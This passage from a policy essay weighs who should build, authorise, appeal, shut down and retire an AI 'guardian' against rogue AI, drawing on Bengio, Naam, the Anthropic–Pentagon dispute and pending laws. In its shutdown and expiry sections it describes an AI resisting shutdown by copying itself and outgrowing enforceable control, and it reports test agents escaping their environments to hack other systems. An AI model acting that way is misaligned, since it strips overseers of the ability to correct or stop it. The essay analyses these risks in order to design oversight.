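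Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He is right that sharing the work doesn't remove the need for force, but it does change how many people have to agree before anyone uses force. A better reason for doubt is that governments have not agreed on a worldwide ban on research that makes dangerous viruses spread more easily, although they have known about it for years and it earns far less money than AI.

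Defenders of pivotal acts usually accept that a competent international effort would be better, but they argue that none exists, so the duty falls on whoever has the AI when the danger comes. They say that group should do only enough to end the emergency, then leave the long-term future to a wider process instead of making its own moral opinions permanent. This answers the charge that they want to rule the world. But the plan relies on the group giving up more power than anyone has ever held, when nobody could force it to.

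The choice between a company acting alone and a joint effort depends heavily on how bad things would otherwise be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company acting alone has a 20 per cent chance of stopping dangerous AI and a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself, through a war, a race or a faulty AI. A joint effort has a 10 per cent chance of stopping dangerous AI and a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If an attempt neither stops dangerous AI nor causes a catastrophe, the world faces the same risk as before.

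| Risk of catastrophe if nobody succeeds | Total risk if the company acts alone | Total risk with a joint effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 46% |
| 74% | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% | 81% |

Two people who agree about everything else can therefore reach different conclusions. One who thinks disaster is nearly certain can reasonably prefer the reckless plan, while one who puts the chance at 50% should reject it. The company would be judging that risk for everyone, and a company that had spent years preparing to act would be a poor judge of it.

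The plan might also be beyond an early aligned AI. If AI improves gradually, as Christiano expects, the first such system will not be able to release tiny machines that melt chips. Its owners would have to hack rival projects and then keep watch for new ones. Foreign governments, some of which have nuclear weapons, might treat this as an act of war. Executives may not dare to try it, but a government might, with a greater risk of escalation. An AI too weak for a pivotal act may also be too weak for anybody to conquer the world with, but a failed or half-successful attempt could still kill a great many people.

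Destroying the chips once would not be enough either, because manufacturers could make more. The company would have to watch the factories for as long as the danger lasted and protect itself against every government it had attacked, which would make it something close to a world government.

If nobody performs a pivotal act, aligning one AI still leaves the danger in place, because a safe AI that doesn't intervene can't prevent a dangerous one. Either defence has to stay ahead of attack indefinitely, or regulation has to keep everyone from building dangerous AI. If governments could enforce that rule on everyone except a few trusted laboratories, they could probably enforce it on those laboratories too. The world would then be safe from this danger even if nobody had solved alignment. Bengio made a similar point in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, writing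 that with perfect coordination people could avoid any experiment that might produce an uncontrolled AI, but that humanity consists of many countries and companies that make their own decisions.

An aligned AI could still help by finding forbidden projects. But only a state can lawfully force people to stop, so a guardian used this way is a tool for enforcing regulation, and somebody has to pass the law first.

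### Five possible builders

A company would build the guardian fastest. The leading ones already have the best models and the engineers who understand them, and Anthropic needed no treaty to start Project Glasswing. But Anthropic also decided by itself which organisations to protect first. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, argued that investors would push a company to expand its market share and keep its discoveries from other laboratories, even though a defence against rogue AI requires sharing them. Investors might also push it towards the less safe design, because an AI that can't act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses.

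A single state has courts, police and taxes, and a democratic one has some right to use them on its own citizens, but not on foreigners, whom a worldwide guardian would also affect. The state would probably also have to buy the AI from a company. Bengio thought authoritarian governments were especially unsuited to the job, because nobody corrects a dictator who is confident and wrong. He also worried about democracies, because political upheaval in the one country with the most advanced AI could endanger everyone. A democracy with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 26 per cent chance of collapsing within 30 years, and whoever took over would also get the guardian.

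A coalition of states could claim to speak for more people. OpenAI's statement *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would cover every project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. In *A CERN for AI*, Gary Marcus recalled a proposal he had made with Anka Reuel for a neutral, non-profit agency that would look for technical solutions as well as rules, with guidance from governments, companies, universities and the public. An inspectorate would be easier to set up because it doesn't have to build anything. A coalition that wanted its own guardian would need thousands of chips and a staff able to keep up with the leading companies. Its members would also have to agree before it acted, which would be hard to do in time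 if an attack took only minutes.

### Bengio's defence laboratories

In a 2023 essay, Bengio proposed that a group of democracies fund a network of independent, non-profit laboratories working on safe AIs that could defend humanity against rogue ones. He called for this as a "Plan B", because some countries will have weak rules, some companies will cut corners and criminals will ignore regulation. The laboratories' only mission would be defence, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. Useful by-products, such as a medical discovery, would go to universities and companies.

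He wanted several laboratories that shared their progress, so that if one accidentally produced a rogue AI, or its country stopped being a democracy, the others could oppose it with AIs at least as capable. Competing approaches might also make faster progress than one central project.

But sharing adds a risk that he did not work out. Suppose each laboratory has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its work to thieves or falling under somebody's control. If ten laboratories share everything, the chance that at least one fails is about 18 per cent, and a thief gets the whole network's work. The chance that six of the ten fail in the same year is about one in 80 million if their failures are independent. The network therefore has more frequent failures but a much smaller chance that nobody is left to respond. That trade-off is good against a coup in one country, but bad if a single theft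 is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bengio also wanted the laboratories to keep their methods secret, since a rogue AI could read anything they published and design attacks around it. That makes sense, but secrecy would make it hard for citizens to supervise the laboratories. Elected representatives or judges with security clearance would have to do it for them, as they already do, with mixed success, for intelligence agencies.

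LawZero is the closest thing to such a laboratory so far, and Canada and Germany have promised it money. But it is still one organisation, without a network to check it. Staff may be as scarce as money. Bengio recently asked workers at the leading AI companies to consider leaving (Scott, 2026, *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*), and public laboratories would need many of the same people. Bengio's later essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) keeps the international approach and names three dangers that call for it: chaos caused by weak actors, the concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs.

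### Naam's case for many AIs

The technologist Ramez Naam would rather have no central guardian. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues for spreading powerful AI as widely as possible and having people use their AIs to check one another's. He thinks the greatest danger is the concentration of power. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing his family's stories of how the government lied. In his view, several companies with closed models are already much safer than one, and open-weight models reduce the risk of monopoly further.

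Naam's practical argument is that defenders need access to AI models. The break-in at Hugging Face supports him, since the company's investigators could work only because they found a model that would answer their questions. His argument from history, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, is weaker. He points out that the over-concentration of power caused some of the last century's worst catastrophes, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on hypothetical cases, so he puts the burden of proof on those who want a single AI. But no AI more capable than people has existed, so history cannot show how dangerous one would be. A reader also objected that having many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not make anyone safer.

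Whether having many AIs protects people depends on what share of attacks by one AI the others can stop. If each owner of a very powerful AI has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of using it for a catastrophic attack, the chance of at least one attempt is about 4 per cent a year with nine owners and more than 99 per cent with a thousand. If the other AIs stop 99 in every 100 attempts, the chance that one succeeds with a thousand owners falls to about 5 per cent a year, roughly the same as with nine owners and no defences. Defences may eventually be that good in software, but few people would expect them to be that good against engineered viruses.

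Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, takes seriously both the danger of concentrating control of superintelligence and the danger of spreading it. He notes that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence could change that, and people would then keep their civil liberties only if its controllers let them. He distinguishes giving everyone an AI from putting a democratic government in charge of one, because the second still leaves a few people with the power. But he also warns that spreading AI raises the risk of catastrophe through competition. He would prefer to pause frontier AI development and offers his analysis as planning in case nobody does.

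Naam said he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Bengio is therefore mostly about how dangerous a single AI will be, and the answer may change as the technology does.

### Giving different people different jobs

In the table below, legitimacy means how good a reason the people affected would have for accepting the guardian's authority, and capture means someone turning the guardian to their own ends.

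| Builder | Speed | Competence | Legitimacy | Resistance to capture | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Fastest | Highest at present | Weak, since it answers to its owners | Weak against investors and its own government | Perhaps nobody can correct it |
| One state | Fast once it has the legal power | Depends on companies | Good at home if democratic, weak abroad | As good as its courts and elections | Whoever takes the state takes the guardian |
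| Coalition of states | Slow | Good for inspection, unproven for building | Best, if membership is wide | Fairly good, though large members may dominate | Deadlock is likelier than tyranny |
| Network of public laboratories | Slow to set up | Unproven at large scale | Good, if democracies set its mission | Good while the laboratories stay independent | The others can respond |
| Many independent AIs | Already under way | Very uneven | Each owner consents, but bystanders do not | Hard to capture as a whole, easy one at a time | Frequent small failures, and perhaps one that nobody stops |

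None of them is best at everything, but the jobs can be split. A company could build the guardian, a regulator could direct it under a published law, and a court could dismiss it. Hospital scanners already work somewhat like this. A manufacturer builds the scanner, the hospital's doctors decide whom to scan, and a regulator can order the hospital to stop using it.

Naam's approach works well for watching and reporting, because a firm can buy monitors from two or three suppliers. A guardian that can shut down other people's systems needs a state's authority, and one that acts across borders needs the agreement of several states. Bengio's laboratories look like the most promising builders of such guardians, because they would have less reason than a company or an army to misuse them, but these laboratories barely exist. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, as forecast, the first powerful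 guardian will almost certainly come from a company, with its government soon to follow.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over which of them could set limits on the use of Anthropic's AI, Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

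President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, as Lawfare reported. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei (2026) answered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

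Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the government's reasons as the appeals court described them. Besides the refusal, officials cited the company's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. They also cited an executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. One official wrote that this made it unclear whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

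Courts have disagreed about the case. On 27 August the federal court for the Northern District of California set aside a separate designation under a narrower law, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the official record behind the government's actions as "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that a supplier can be a risk by controlling how a product works, whatever its motives. When Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, the court answered that the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber", and that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version.

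The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage and deception, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

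Both sides have a point that applies to guardians. A guardian needs updates to recognise new dangers, and whoever trains the updates can change what it protects. A government that relies on a guardian for defence has good reason to worry that the supplier might withdraw it in a crisis. But allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and a government can change the law or interpret it loosely. Without other limits, it could use a guardian built to watch AI agents for surveillance of political opponents.

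Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May, even while defending the designation in court, the government was working out how to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyberattacks. The agency that most needs a guardian may have very few suppliers to choose from, and may be in a dispute with one of them.

Neither the company nor the Pentagon represents everyone whom such a system would affect. A contract for a guardian could address the worst of both sides' fears by taking some decisions away from each. For instance, the government could keep a tested copy that the supplier can't switch off, which would prevent a sudden withdrawal. An independent body would have to approve every update and every new kind of use, so the government couldn't extend the guardian's work on its own.

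### What current law allows

Governments already have, or may soon have, the power to stop a dangerous AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, none of them law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, and allow limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

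The European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web (August 2026), the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported in December that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that got out of their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the law would not cover one of the places where a powerful AI is most likely to escape.

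These powers would apply to guardians as well as to the systems they oppose. Approval before release could protect people from a faulty guardian, but would also lengthen the deployment lag. Liability would give a guardian's maker a strong reason to avoid wrongful shutdowns, but might also deter it from offering the service at all. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, whereas Glasswing's members had seven months before an open-weight model caught up.

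Blocking a model is also much simpler than directing one. A regulator can forbid a sale without deciding whom a guardian may disconnect, who hears complaints or when the guardian's authority ends. Somebody has to set those terms in a separate mandate.

### Permitted actions

The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, while Anthropic wanted to exclude two. A powerful guardian needs a narrower mandate than either, one that lists what it may do and forbids the rest. For example, it might be allowed to disconnect an AI agent that is copying itself onto other people's computers, but not to delete the agent, search its owner's messages or block the owner's bank account. This list will sometimes stop the guardian from doing something useful that nobody foresaw. Its directors can then ask for a wider mandate, which is safer than letting the guardian widen its own.

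OpenAI suggested that its proposed international authority concentrate on risks to humanity's survival and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country. This limit is sensible because governments that disagree about free speech can still agree that nobody should release a plague.

The mandate should also specify how many people must approve a serious action. Suppose ten governments vote on whether to shut down a foreign data centre. Each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified order and a 20 per cent chance of approving an unjustified one, and they decide independently.

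| Votes needed | Chance of approving a justified order | Chance of approving an unjustified order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | about 1 in 13,000 |
| 10 of 10 | 35% | about 1 in 10 million |

Giving every member a veto would make the guardian nearly useless, and requiring eight votes looks much better. Governments vote in blocs, so the risk of an unjustified order would be higher than if they voted independently. Stopping the guardian should take fewer votes than starting it. Letting any three members suspend an action for two days could prevent a lot of harm with little downside, unless an attacker had influence over three of them.

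*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly could also join elected governments in deciding what a guardian may do. It would have no police or army to enforce its decisions, but a government that ignored them would at least have to explain why.

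### The cost to people's freedom

The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold ask what people would lose if AI had to police human values as well as share them. They argue that, for safety, people will want powerful machines to behave better than humans, who often ignore the suffering of strangers. This creates what they call the "getting started" problem of telling the machines what to aim for when people are confused about it themselves. Success would lead to the "destination" problem, in which machines that are better at morality would discourage lapses people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group, perhaps so skilfully that nobody noticed the restrictions. Price and Vold wonder whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

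Price and Vold give the modest example of an AI that allocates a health service's resources. It might be fairer and more efficient than people, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. Price and Vold accept that losing the freedom to do wrong can be progress, as it was when countries abolished slavery and child labour. But people won those reforms by argument, and could have kept arguing about them afterwards. People can't campaign against a rule if a machine enforces it and nobody can see it.

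So how much freedom people lose depends on more than how much the guardian forbids. A mandate can reduce the loss by requiring the guardian to tell people whenever it stops them and which rule it applied. It can also confine the guardian to stopping other AIs, but this protects people less than it seems to, because a guardian that watches an AI assistant also watches anyone who does all their work through it.

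### Appeals

People need a way to appeal against the guardian's decisions, and the appeals process has to handle the volume. Suppose a guardian puts a million AI actions on hold every day and is wrong about 1 per cent of them. If everyone affected appeals, there will be 10,000 justified appeals a day. If each official can decide 20 a day, those alone would take 500 officials, and the unjustified appeals would take more.

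Review can get stricter as a hold does more harm to the person affected. The guardian might hold an action for an hour on its own. A human would have to approve any longer hold, and a judge would have to approve any hold of more than a week. If nobody reviewed a case in time, the hold would end, except in a short list of very dangerous cases, such as an order for a pandemic virus's DNA. An AI could help sort the appeals, but it should not be a copy of the guardian, because a copy would probably repeat the original mistake.

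### Shutdown

The people who can switch the guardian off should not be the people who profit from it or give it orders. They must also be able to switch it off in practice. Bengio warned in 2023 that an AI that resisted shutdown might copy itself to other computers and find its own power supply. A guardian with access to thousands of networks would have many places to copy itself.

One precaution is to make the guardian depend on people for something it cannot easily get elsewhere. For example, its chips might need a new digital key every week, and five organisations in different countries might each hold part of it. The guardian would stop unless enough of them agreed to let it continue. That is better than an off switch that someone has to reach in time, but an attacker could shut the guardian down by disabling enough of those organisations.

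Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that human staff are another safeguard, which automation would remove. If engineers still have to maintain the guardian's data centres by hand, they can refuse to keep it running when it is misused. Replacing them with robots might save money, but the public would lose one of its last ways to stop that misuse.

### Expiry and handover

An expiry date lets people dismiss a guardian without proving that it has done wrong. It works best if the mandate ends automatically unless a new vote renews it. Legislatures often renew emergency powers with little debate, so renewal could require a larger majority each time, or an outside review first.

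An expiry date does not help if the guardian can ignore it. A court can order a company to switch off its AI, but it cannot enforce that order against a superintelligence that controls the police. Goertzel's 200-year term for his AI nanny has the same weakness. To enforce an expiry date from outside, people need other systems that are together stronger than the guardian, or control of something it needs. They could lose both advantages as the guardian improves.

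The guardian's term therefore has to end while people can still enforce its end. Suppose a guardian starts out half as powerful as all the people and AIs that could oppose it, as far as anyone can measure that. If its power grows by 40 per cent a year and theirs by 20 per cent, it catches up after about four and a half years. A ten-year mandate would then have more than five years left, and people could no longer force it to end. With a two-year mandate, the guardian would be about 68 per cent as powerful as its potential opponents when the term ended, and they could probably still remove it. Limiting the guardian's growth would also help, but it might then fall behind the dangers it was meant to stop.

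Bengio's network would make enforcement more realistic than a single guardian would, because the other laboratories would have AIs of similar ability, though they would have to be willing to use them. A guardian that everybody depends on would be very hard to dismiss even if it did not resist. Users objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and they would object much more strongly to losing a guardian that protected their hospitals and banks.

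Ending one guardian's term also leaves a gap unless another is ready, and attackers would know the date. The replacement should therefore complete its months of trial, with no power to act, while the old guardian is still on duty. The old guardian should not choose or approve its successor, since it might favour one that shares its faults. The owners could then remove the old guardian's powers one at a time, starting with the most dangerous, and keep a copy of it offline in case the new one fails. If the old guardian objects to any of this, its directors should hear its reasons, because it may have noticed a real danger, but people and systems that don't depend on it should decide.
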